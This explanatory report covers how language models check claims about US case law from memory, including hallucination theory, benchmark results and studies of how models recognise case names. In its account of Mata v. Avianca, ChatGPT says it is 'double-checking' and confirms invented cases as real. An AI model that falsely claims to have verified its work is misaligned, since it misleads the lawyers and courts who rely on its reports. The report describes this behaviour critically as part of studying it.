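# Checking claims about court cases from a language model's memory

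## What it means to check a claim about a court case from memory

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of writing, including court opinions. People can ask it about a case-law claim, which is a statement about what a court decided, the facts of the case, or the rule the decision stands for. A check from memory is one where the user supplies no court document and the model has no search tool, so the answer can come only from what the model retained in training. Researchers have studied these checks mostly with cases from the United States, so the legal terms below are American.

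The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit over a knee injury on a flight to New York. Steven Schwartz, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for decisions that would help his case, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief citing several that did not exist. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find them. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz had asked ChatGPT about the leading citation, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of American law. Schwartz also asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT replied that they were real.

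Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when this happened. His first affidavit suggested that he asked before filing and that the answers misled him. In his second, he said he asked after Judge Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the answer was worthless. Castel treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

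*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that fabricated citations have since turned up in more than 1,000 court filings. Most discussion of them is about how the brief was drafted. But when Schwartz asked the model about Varghese, he was asking it to verify a citation, and it could only check against the same memory that had produced the citation.

### Citations, holdings and precedents

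A case citation gives the names of the parties and a place to find the decision. For example, *Engel v. Vitale*, 370 U.S. 421 (1962), is in volume 370 of the *United States Reports*, at page 421. A series of volumes like this is called a reporter. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the *United States Reports* contain only Supreme Court decisions, while the *Federal Reporter* covers the federal appeals courts and the *Federal Supplement* covers the federal trial courts. Someone who has never heard of a case can therefore still learn something about the court from the citation. The citation for Varghese, 925 F.3d 1339, had the right form for an appeals court, but in the actual volume that page is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court on a different matter.

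The opinion is the court's written explanation of its decision. It sets out the facts, meaning what happened between the parties, and the holding, which is the legal rule the court applied to decide the case. Later courts may have to follow the holding, and a decision they treat as authority in this way is a precedent. A judge who disagrees with the result may write a dissent, which appears alongside the court's opinion but is not binding. Dissents can be widely quoted, so a sentence that sounds like the law of a case may come from a dissent.

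Reversal and overruling are easy to confuse. A higher court reverses a lower court's judgment by setting it aside in the same case, while a court overrules a precedent by declaring in a later case that it is no longer law. The official report of *Engel* has the word "reversed" on its first page because the Supreme Court set aside a judgment of New York's highest court. *Engel* remained a precedent, but someone who remembered only that "Engel" and "reversed" appeared together could think it had been overruled.

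### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Dahl and colleagues write this as drawing token *n* from the distribution Pr[*xₙ* | *x₁*, …, *xₙ₋₁*]. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to pick a less probable token; at zero it should always pick the most probable one. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that its predictions fit the training text. The model's memory, or parametric knowledge, is whatever it can reproduce from its weights alone after training.

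A language model checking a claim from memory generates an answer without looking the case up. Schwartz had thought ChatGPT was a very sophisticated search engine working from publicly available information, according to his declaration, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. ChatGPT's output did little to correct him. In the transcript reproduced by the AI Incident Database, its confirmation of Varghese opens with an apology and the words "Upon double-checking". In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) objected that the chatbot could not double-check anything. He guessed that its training data held many conversations in which someone asks "are you sure?" and the other person reports having checked, which would make the phrase a likely continuation whether or not any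 checking had taken place.

When a model instead checks a claim against the text, the prompt contains the opinion or a summary of it. The user may have pasted this in, or a search tool may have fetched it. Research papers often call the check from memory "closed-book" or "naive". Many current chatbots can search, so a user may not know which kind of check the model did unless the answer links to a document the user can open.

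The two checks invite different mistakes. Dahl and colleagues sort legal hallucinations, which in this report means outputs that misstate the law or the facts of a case, by what the output conflicts with:

- the prompt, as when a model summarises an opinion and mischaracterises it;
- the training data, when the output does not follow from anything the model learned;
- the facts of the world, when the output misstates the law.

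Conflict with the training data differs from the other two kinds because an output can be true and still count as a hallucination. Dahl and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that correctly supplies the real name of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, though it had no basis for the answer. They add that some departure from the training data may even help a lawyer who wants a novel argument.

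When a model checks a claim from memory, the error that matters is a conflict between its answer and the facts, and Dahl and colleagues test only for this kind of error. Some of these errors come from the training data. After a court overrules a precedent, opinions that relied on it remain in the data, so a model can accurately reproduce what it learned and still be wrong about current law. Once the prompt includes the opinion, the main concern is whether the answer conflicts with the prompt.

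These aims can also conflict. If a question contains a false premise, such as a request for the holding of an invented case, an answer that accepts the premise is faithful to the prompt but false about the world. Dahl and colleagues leave open how sceptical a model should be of its prompt, and think the answer may differ between experienced lawyers and people representing themselves. The answer seems clearer when the task is to check a claim, because a model that defers to the claim has not tested it.

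### One claim, step by step

To check a claim about a court case from memory, a model has to identify the case, recall its facts and holding, compare them with the claim, and establish whether the case is still law. Then it has to give a verdict or abstain, which means declining to give one because it lacks the knowledge or evidence. A model doesn't have to perform these steps separately or in this order, but distinguishing them helps locate the error when a verdict is wrong.

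*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026), a test set of everyday claims about Supreme Court decisions, uses the sentence "The Supreme Court banned school prayer" to show how much ordinary speech differs from the language of judges.

The sentence names no case, so the model must first identify the case it describes. *Engel v. Vitale* is the natural candidate, but the sentence could also describe one of the later decisions that Masugi mentions in *Engel v. Vitale*, on moments of silence in Alabama schools (*Wallace v. Jaffree*), prayer at graduation ceremonies (*Lee v. Weisman*) and prayer before high-school football games (*Santa Fe Independent School District v. Doe*, 2000). A model that picks the football case may recall it perfectly and still judge the claim against the wrong facts. When a claim does name a case, the name or citation may be wrong. Liu and colleagues distinguish five kinds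 of citation error. Two of them, a citation that leads to no case and a case name attached to another case's citation, are errors of identification. The other three, a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a misdescribed holding, concern what a real case contains, so they belong to recall.

A model checking a claim about *Engel v. Vitale* (1962) should recall the facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's official report. A school board in New Hyde Park, New York, had every class say a short prayer aloud each morning in the presence of a teacher. The State Board of Regents, which had broad powers over New York's public schools, had written the prayer. The parents of ten pupils sued. New York's courts allowed the practice as long as the schools did not force any pupil to join in over an objection. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to one, and held that state officials may not compose an official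 prayer and require public schools to have it recited at the start of the day, even if the prayer favours no denomination and pupils can stay silent or leave the room.

A model could plausibly get *Engel* wrong by recalling that the school forced children to pray. That error fits the outcome but changes the rule. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, based the decision on the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion". He wrote that a violation does not depend on direct compulsion. A model that gets this fact wrong could then accept the false claim that *Engel* permits official prayers when participation is voluntary. The invented Varghese opinion also contained errors of recall. One of the real cases it cited, *In re Rimstat*, concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and, as Castel pointed out, does not discuss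 the bankruptcy question at issue.

Even with the right case and the right holding, the claim is hard to check because "school prayer" has two meanings. *Engel* supports the claim if the phrase means prayers that officials write and schools organise, but not if it means any praying in a school, since the Court did not decide anything about a pupil who prays privately at lunch. Putta and colleagues pair the everyday sentence with the formal holding as its supporting evidence, which seems fair for ordinary speech, though a lawyer would want to add the word "official". The holding can also be stated more or less broadly. Black wrote that drafting official prayers for people to say is "no part of the business of government", which applies well beyond schools. On a borderline claim, the verdict may depend on which formulation the model retrieves.

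Checking whether *Engel* is still law requires sources beyond the 1962 opinion, since no opinion records its own later history. The Court has not overruled *Engel* and, as Masugi notes, later extended its principle to the football games. Ansari and John (2026), in *What "Let the Record Show" Teaches About How We Can Take Action*, still treat the decision as protecting pupils, while describing new state efforts to bring official religion into classrooms. They write for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York affiliate represented the families in *Engel*, so they are hardly neutral about its merits.

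The law around *Engel* is still changing, however. In August 2026 civil rights advocates asked the Supreme Court to review a Texas law that requires public schools to display the Ten Commandments. The case could set a new national standard for religious expression in classrooms, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court asked to review Texas law requiring the Ten Commandments in public schools* (2026). By late November the Court had not decided whether to take the case, and Schneider (2026), in *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year…*, expected no decision on whether to take it before 2027. A ruling on displays might not affect *Engel*, but a model that finished training before a ruling cannot have learned of it, and nothing in the model's weights indicates what happened later.

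A past-tense claim about a ruling may also be meant as a claim about current law. Read narrowly, "The Supreme Court banned school prayer" describes what happened in 1962, and it would stay true even if the Court overruled *Engel* tomorrow. But many people who say it mean that the ban is still in force, which would be false after an overruling. A good verdict has to make clear which meaning it applies to.

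### Three different answers

If a model does not confirm a claim at the last step, it can give at least three other answers, which are not interchangeable.

"False" means the case contradicts the claim. If someone says *Engel* allowed official prayers as long as pupils could leave the room, the answer is "false", because the Court held the opposite.

"Not supported by this case" is a weaker verdict than "false." Suppose the claim is that *Engel* barred prayers before high-school football games. *Engel* was not about football games, so it does not establish the point, but the Court applied the same principle to such prayers in 2000. Answering "false" might leave the user thinking that these prayers are lawful, and answering "true" would lead a lawyer to cite the wrong case.

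The answer "I do not know" describes the model's memory and leaves open whether the claim is correct. It is appropriate when the case is too obscure for the model to remember, or when the memory is too vague to determine whether the claim matches it. Dahl and colleagues do not count an explicit abstention as a hallucination, because a model that declines to answer has asserted nothing about the case. The labels in *CaseFacts* are "supported", "refuted" and "overruled", with no label for "I do not know".

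The hardest judgments to tell apart from memory are "this case does not exist" and "I do not know this case". Someone with the *Federal Reporter* can settle the question for Varghese by turning to the cited page, where a different decision appears. A model's memory is incomplete, so failing to recall a case is weak evidence that the case does not exist. People also draw the wrong conclusion when they cannot find a case. Schwartz searched for the full Varghese opinion without success. He testified that when the airline's lawyers said they could not find it either, he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access. He should have said "I do not know" and kept looking, but he took that possibility as a reason to stand by the citation.

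A false acceptance, which labels a false or unsupported claim as true, is also worse than a needless abstention. It gives the user a reason not to check the claim, whereas after a needless abstention the user only has to search a database for a few minutes.

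## How a model comes to know case law, and how well it recognises a case

A model can check a claim from memory only if its training text covered the case. American opinions are available in bulk. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, on a Harvard Law Library collection of 3,446,187 federal and state decisions from 1965 onwards. The collection was 37 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the books and Wikipedia articles Google used to train the original BERT. The companies behind most commercial chatbots do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot count the opinions in it. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) thinks the companies probably used the same public opinions.

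A model can learn about a case from the opinion itself and from later texts that discuss it. Later courts that cite the opinion often add a parenthesis that begins with "holding that" and gives the rule in a sentence. Journalists, teachers and campaigners also write about the better-known cases. *Engel v. Vitale* probably appears in thousands of documents, which state its holding in many different ways. A routine ruling by a federal trial court may appear only once, with its name and citation in the heading and its holding somewhere in the middle. Several websites may carry copies of the ruling, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that developers put significant effort into removing duplicates from training text.

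Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, so a fact that recurs in many documents influences them more than a fact that appears once. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for this effect in two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked about S&P 500 closing prices, which people write about a great deal; NBA scores, which get less coverage; and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which get very little. For each fact, dated between 2002 and 2024, they tested whether the model could state the value, accept the correct value and reject a wrong one.

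The models could neither state nor verify a value when coverage was thinnest. With somewhat more coverage they could verify a value but not produce it, and with plenty they could do both. They reached this last stage with share prices from earlier years than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers from any year. The researchers could only infer coverage from the topic and the date, and they did not test legal facts. If the same pattern holds for case law, models should handle landmark cases much as they handled share prices, and uncited trial-court orders much as they handled lottery numbers.

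### The bound for facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala gave a mathematical reason to expect errors about rare facts. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a pattern. For example, knowing the court and the year narrows down the volume an opinion appears in, but there is no way to derive the page on which it begins.

The argument rests on an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which the 2025 version of the proof credits to Alan Turing. Suppose someone draws citations at random from legal writing, and a fifth of the draws are of cases that come up exactly once. Then roughly a fifth of future draws should be of cases that have not come up before. A model asked for the citation of an unseen case can only guess, and almost every guess will be wrong. The argument uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many the model has never seen, so it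 allows that a model may remember the facts it saw once perfectly well.

Kalai and Vempala proved their version for a model that writes text without any prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to the answer "I don't know". Their setting has these assumptions:

- each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of every other question;
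- the training text never gives a wrong answer, though it may give "I don't know";
- users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training text.

Let *N* be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. Write |*E*| for the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taking the question with the fewest. Then, with probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

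err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It considers the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, just scaling the model's probabilities for those answers up or down would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

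Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of the form "the citation of case X is Y", and 20 million of them concern a case whose citation appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. If each case has a million possible wrong citations, the second term is 0.000002 and can be ignored. The third term is about 0.015. With a δ of 0.02, also invented, the bound is

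0.20 − 0.015 − 0.02 = 0.165,

so the model would get at least 16.5% of citations wrong. If only 2 million of the statements were singletons, the rate would be 0.02, the right-hand side would fall below zero, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. The size of the sample matters too. With one million statements and the original rate of 0.20, the third term grows to about 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 6.2%. That is because the bound is looser for small samples, and it doesn't mean that a model with less training text would do better.

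The 16.5% average weights each case by how often it appears in the training text, so famous cases count heavily. Someone who asks mainly about obscure rulings should expect worse results. Collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

The bound applies only partly to checking case-law claims. A holding is less arbitrary than a page number, since a lawyer who knows the court, the year and the subject can often guess which way a case went. The theorem also covers only base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know". Later training can bring a model closer to this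 behaviour, although they argue that tests that reward guessing work against this. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the original bound also gives no useful limit once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless another assumption is made about their probabilities.

The biggest gap is that the singleton bound is uninformative for true-or-false questions. These have only one wrong answer, so the second term becomes 2/1 = 2 and the bound is again below zero. The singleton argument therefore predicts errors when a model has to produce a citation, but not when it only has to confirm or reject one. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, including those with two options. In that theorem, the minimum error depends on how well the best available model of a given type could separate valid answers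 from invalid ones, which can't be determined from a count of singletons.

The theory also doesn't explain errors about cases that the training text mentions repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, because most articles appear in several places. They suggest that limited capacity may be another cause, since a model's weights have to encode much more than titles. The same reasoning should apply to a precedent that dozens of courts have cited, so it is worth testing directly how much of this case law models retain.

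### Testing memorised case law with CaseHOLD

Zheng and colleagues built the CaseHOLD dataset from the parentheses in which judges sum up other cases. Each of its 53,137 questions gives a passage from an opinion with one of these summaries removed, and five holdings that might fill the gap. The correct one is what the judge wrote. The researchers took the other four from citations of other cases, choosing holdings with wording similar to the correct answer but limiting the similarity so that the question remained answerable. A law student scored 94% on a pilot version.

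In CaseHOLD's published example, the passage discusses whether the unauthorised use of the Del Monico's name on restaurants and products confused consumers, then cites *CommScope v. CommScope*. The right option is about a company that registered a name confusingly similar to a trademark, while the wrong ones include a breach of contract and interference with someone else's business. A careful reader could choose correctly without having heard of the case, so a high score on CaseHOLD does not by itself show that a model remembers any case law.

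Training on opinions helped. Zheng and colleagues measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged over the five answer positions. BERT scored 0.623 after extra training on Wikipedia, and 0.695 when they trained it on case law with a legal vocabulary. The opinions behind the questions were not in the training text, so the model could not have memorised the passages. It may have learned about the cited cases from other opinions, or become better at legal language.

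Arvin tried to distinguish models' memory of cases from their reading of the passages in front of them. Eight general-purpose models answered the 5,314 questions in CaseHOLD's test set, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a macro F1 of 0.744. Arvin then had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, replace the case names and citations in the passages with plausible invented ones, leaving the legal discussion intact. The median rewrite changed 91 characters, or about a tenth of the text. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin considers this evidence against rote memorisation, but inconclusive.

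The result shows that GPT-4o could answer without recognising the case. It leaves open whether GPT-4o would have recognised the case if it had needed to, and that is what matters for a check from memory, where there is no passage to read. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, added the missing test. A model, GPT-6 Luna, rewrote a random sample of 500 test passages in Arvin's manner, and Demir kept the 406 that passed automatic checks. Ten models then answered four versions of each question: the full passage, the anonymised passage, the passage without the citation of the case in question, and that citation with no passage at all. Six of them were ordinary generative models. The other four were "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the ten:

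| Model | Full passage | Anonymised | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

Given only the citation, the two strongest models picked the right holding in roughly three of four questions, and even the weakest did better than the 20% expected from guessing. When the models had the passage, anonymising the names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points across all ten. Demir concludes that the models know much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge when they have the passage.

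The second half of that conclusion seems secure, because Arvin found the same with a different model. The 74.4% is less secure as a measure of memory, because Demir does not report how the models did with the five options and no citation. The wrong options were chosen for their resemblance to the right one, so a model might score above the 20% expected by chance by picking the option that the others most resemble. The citation also gives hints. Two companies called CommScope suing each other are probably in a dispute about a name, and "United States v." often introduces a criminal case. A stronger model is likely to make better use of such hints, so even the wide gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-mini is not purely a difference in memory.

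The choice of cases also inflates the models' scores. CaseHOLD includes a case only if another court cited it and summarised its holding. The opinions in CaseHOLD are public and date from before 2021, so a model may have seen the exact sentence it has to pick. For someone checking a claim, it makes little difference whether a model learned the holding from the opinion or from a later judge's summary. But the score for uncited trial-court rulings, which CaseHOLD leaves out, would probably be a good deal lower than 74.4%.

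### Why choosing a holding is easier than recalling one

A model can often choose the right holding with only a vague memory of the case. One of the CaseHOLD questions that Arvin prints cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*, a 1986 appeals court decision. The right option is that requiring reasonable suspicion for searches on the high seas satisfies the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The other four options also concern searches, but none mentions the sea. A model that remembered only that the case involved a ship could still choose correctly. To state the holding without the options, it would have to produce "reasonable suspicion", which is the part a lawyer needs.

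Generating an answer also gives a model more chances to go wrong, because it has to pick a series of tokens, while choosing among options may take only one. To test how the abilities to verify and produce facts develop, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten sentences about each. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At some stages, a model verified facts well above chance but produced almost no correct answers.

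When the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This suggests that a model may be able to judge a claim about a case from memory even when it could not have stated the holding.

However, when Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the same experiments and trained the models on the new version, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Nothing in the new training text indicated that the old answer was wrong. The same problem could arise with precedents that courts later overrule.

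A false claim is harder to reject when it is plausible. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model can more easily reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France. False claims about cases tend to be plausible, like "London". If a user falsely claims that *Wright-Barker* required a warrant for searches on the high seas, a model's vague memory that the case involved a ship makes the claim seem more likely, even though the same memory was enough to pick the right option out of five.

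Checking a single claim is also harder than answering a CaseHOLD question because the claim comes with no alternatives and may be false. In the citation-only test, the model could assume that one of the options was right and look for the best match. With a single claim, it has to judge whether the match is good enough. When Demir removed the right holding from some questions and added "none of these" as an option, most models still picked a holding in most of those questions. The citation-only scores therefore probably overestimate how well the same models would check a claim about the same cases.

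### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

A model needs some way to register that it has a memory before it can judge whether that memory is good enough. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a mechanism inside Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns that people can often interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

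They found some patterns that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. A "known" pattern responded to LeBron James, for example, and an "unknown" pattern responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These patterns affected the answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smallest Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions, and they could also make it decline questions about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. They traced part of the mechanism to the components that fetch facts about a name, which paid less attention to the name when the "unknown" pattern was strong.

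Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that pushes the model to say it lacks information is active by default, and a "known entity" pattern switches it off when the question is about someone like the basketball player Michael Jordan. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the circuit stayed on. When the researchers activated the "known answer" pattern, Claude answered that Batkin played chess.

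The same misfire can happen without any interference. According to Anthropic, the "known entity" pattern may become active when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This suppresses the default refusal, and the model gives a plausible answer with no factual basis. Recognising a name is therefore partly separate from knowing facts about the person.

Other work suggests what is missing in such cases. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports individual neurons through which a model retrieves what it has stored about one entity. Suppressing them made the model fail to recall facts about that entity, though the effect was clear mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared real names with invented ones inside a model. The real names carried associations, such as radioactivity for Curie, while the invented ones carried only fragments of the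 name. But the spread of the model's output probabilities alone was not enough to distinguish confident recall from confident invention. Researchers may therefore find a difference inside a model that does not show in how sure its answer looks.

Asking the model whether it recognises the name is not a reliable substitute. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma yes-or-no questions about whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, and it leaned towards yes even for names it knew nothing about. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT much the same question about Varghese.

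A familiar name can also lead a more recent model to give an unsupported answer. For *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave some of these people the name of a public figure, and asked three commercial models for details that the texts left out. The models were supposed to answer only from the text, so the right response was that the text did not include the detail. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used that figure's name than when the same text used an invented one. The effect appeared only for figures the model recognised.

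This evidence doesn't directly show what happens with court cases. Ferrando and colleagues tested players, films, cities and songs, and the examples from Anthropic and from Wang and Song are people. A model could well be more likely to falsely recognise a case name, because case names are made up of names it may have learned elsewhere. An invented suit against Delta Air Lines names a real company that a model has learned plenty of facts about, and it has the same form as thousands of real cases. If recognising the airline is enough to switch off the default refusal, the model will answer a question about a case that was never in its training data.

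## How often models misstate case names, citations and holdings

The largest body of evidence on how often models get court cases wrong comes from Dahl and colleagues, who asked four models more than 800,000 questions about American cases without giving them anything to read. The models, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. All four are long out of date, so their error rates are only of historical interest. The study's design still matters because people still quote its headline figure and later researchers have reused its data.

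The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of federal court: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district (trial) courts. They balanced the sample over time and place, so it includes many nineteenth-century decisions and rulings from thinly populated states. Most of these cases are obscure. People who ask a chatbot about a case probably have a better-known one in mind, so the error rates are probably too high for their questions. However, the sample left out state courts and every ruling that never appeared in the main federal reporters.

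The fourteen tasks came in three levels of difficulty:

- Low: say whether the case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the majority opinion.
- Moderate: say whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court, quote a passage, name a precedent the opinion cites, and give the year in which a later court overruled the case.
- High: say whether two cases agree, and state a case's facts, how it reached the court, what happened to it afterwards, its core legal question and its central holding.

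The models answered most questions both "zero-shot", where the prompt contained only the question, and "few-shot", where the prompt began with some example questions and correct answers, such as the citation for *Brown v. Board of Education*.

### Two ways to count an error

For nine of the tasks, Dahl and colleagues could look up the right answer in databases of court records. They set the temperature to zero, took the model's answer and compared it with the record. Over *N* questions, the estimated hallucination rate is

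π̂ = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[answer ≠ record],

where **1**[…] is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The scoring allowed some leeway. A roughly matching name counted as the right author, and any passage from the majority opinion counted as a correct quotation.

The databases do not record holdings in a form that a program can compare, so for the remaining five tasks the researchers looked for contradictions. They raised the temperature to one, asked each question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers were consistent. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, which gives

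π ≥ (1/*N*) Σ **1**[answer₁ contradicts answer₂].

For example, requests for the holding of *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company* produced two different answers. One was that an insurer owes no more than a ship's actual value at the time of its loss, and the other was that a foreign insurance company can sue in federal court only if it does business in the state. GPT-4's judgments agreed with those of two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

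This method misses any error that a model repeats, so Dahl and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the later history of only 8% of Supreme Court cases, mainly because it tended to answer that the litigation had ended there. The Supreme Court often sends cases back to a lower court, so many of those consistent answers may be wrong.

The contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of cases in which a model errs at least once in two tries, but it can exceed the share of answers that are false. Suppose a model states the right holding 70% of the time and otherwise invents a different one each time. Both answers are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, so the contradiction rate is 51%, although only 30% of the answers are false. A contradiction rate of *c* guarantees only that *c*/2 of the answers are false, because a contradictory pair may contain just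 one false answer. GPT-4 may also have been too strict in judging contradictions. A court can decide two separate points in one case, so two answers about different issues could both be true. The figures for holdings could therefore be too high or too low, and finding out which would require checking the answers against the opinions.

### Error rates by task

The table gives the percentage of answers that Dahl and colleagues counted as hallucinations for the Supreme Court, appeals courts and trial courts, in that order. The first seven rows are few-shot results. The last row gives contradiction rates from zero-shot prompts, with only 100 cases per level of court.

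| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 18.1 / 12.9 / 4.8 | 2.9 / 1.8 / 0.4 | 2.9 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Court | 0 / 49.1 / 83.1 | 0 / 64.1 / 87.0 | 0 / 70.3 / 84.2 | 0.5 / 67.9 / 87.0 |
| Citation | 68.9 / 46.8 / 27.0 | 64.1 / 92.0 / 94.2 | 83.3 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 95.3 / 100 / 100 |
| Author | 79.9 / 96.2 / 92.1 | 83.0 / 96.7 / 94.1 | 85.9 / 98.8 / 98.4 | 88.1 / 99.3 / 98.7 |
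| Affirmed or reversed | 45.2 / 49.8 / – | 49.6 / 48.9 / – | 50.1 / 50.1 / – | 50.2 / 50.1 / – |
| Quotation | 85.4 / 63.7 / 74.3 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.7 / 100 | 99.2 / 100 / 100 |
| Cited precedent | 82.8 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 91.6 / 97.6 / 95.6 | 95.3 / 99.3 / 99.4 | 99.3 / 99.9 / 99.7 |
| Central holding | 60 / 83 / 77 | 73 / 87 / 73 | 78 / 95 / 93 | 92 / 95 / 84 |

Some of these tasks hardly test memory. The prompt for the court task included the citation, which shows whether the Supreme Court decided the case, so a model could name that court without knowing the case. For lower-court cases, it had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 trial courts, and the error rates rose accordingly.

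When asked whether a court affirmed or reversed, the models were wrong about half the time, as they would be if they guessed at random. GPT-4 did slightly better on Supreme Court cases, with an error rate of 45.2%. This suggests the models are poorly suited to checking claims about holdings, since it is hard to describe a holding without knowing which side won.

When asked to name a precedent cited in a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 gave a wrong one for 82.8% of decisions, even though opinions often cite dozens of cases and any one of them would have counted. The models also did badly at naming who wrote an opinion. In their wrong answers, Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean. These errors look plausible because both men did write opinions for the Court.

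GPT-4 had the lowest contradiction rate for holdings, at 60% on Supreme Court cases. In an earlier test that Dahl and colleagues use for comparison, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 14.3% of general-knowledge questions. Each figure in the last row is based on 100 cases and has a standard error of two to five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### What the 58% and 88% measure

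Dahl and colleagues report overall hallucination rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These figures pool the nine tasks with known answers across all three levels of court. They exclude central holdings, so the 58% is not the share of holdings that GPT-4 got wrong.

The average error rate also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-4's 58% combines a 0% error rate for naming the Supreme Court with a 96.2% error rate for naming the author of an appeals court opinion. Llama 2's 88% is partly due to its answering "no" to every question about whether a case existed in the few-shot condition. The last example in that prompt was an invented case, *Columbia University v. Rodham*, with the answer "No", and Llama 2 may have repeated that answer.

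The headline figures, including 58% for GPT-4, come from few-shot prompts, which contain example answers. Most people asking a chatbot about a case would not include these. A simple average of GPT-4's zero-shot rates on the same tasks is about 54%. Dahl and colleagues preferred few-shot prompts because the answers were easier to process and because the examples overcame the reluctance to answer that companies train into their models. That makes sense for measuring a model's knowledge, but this reluctance also protects users from invented answers, so the 58% is not the best guide to what an ordinary GPT-4 user would have encountered.

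### Real cases and invented ones

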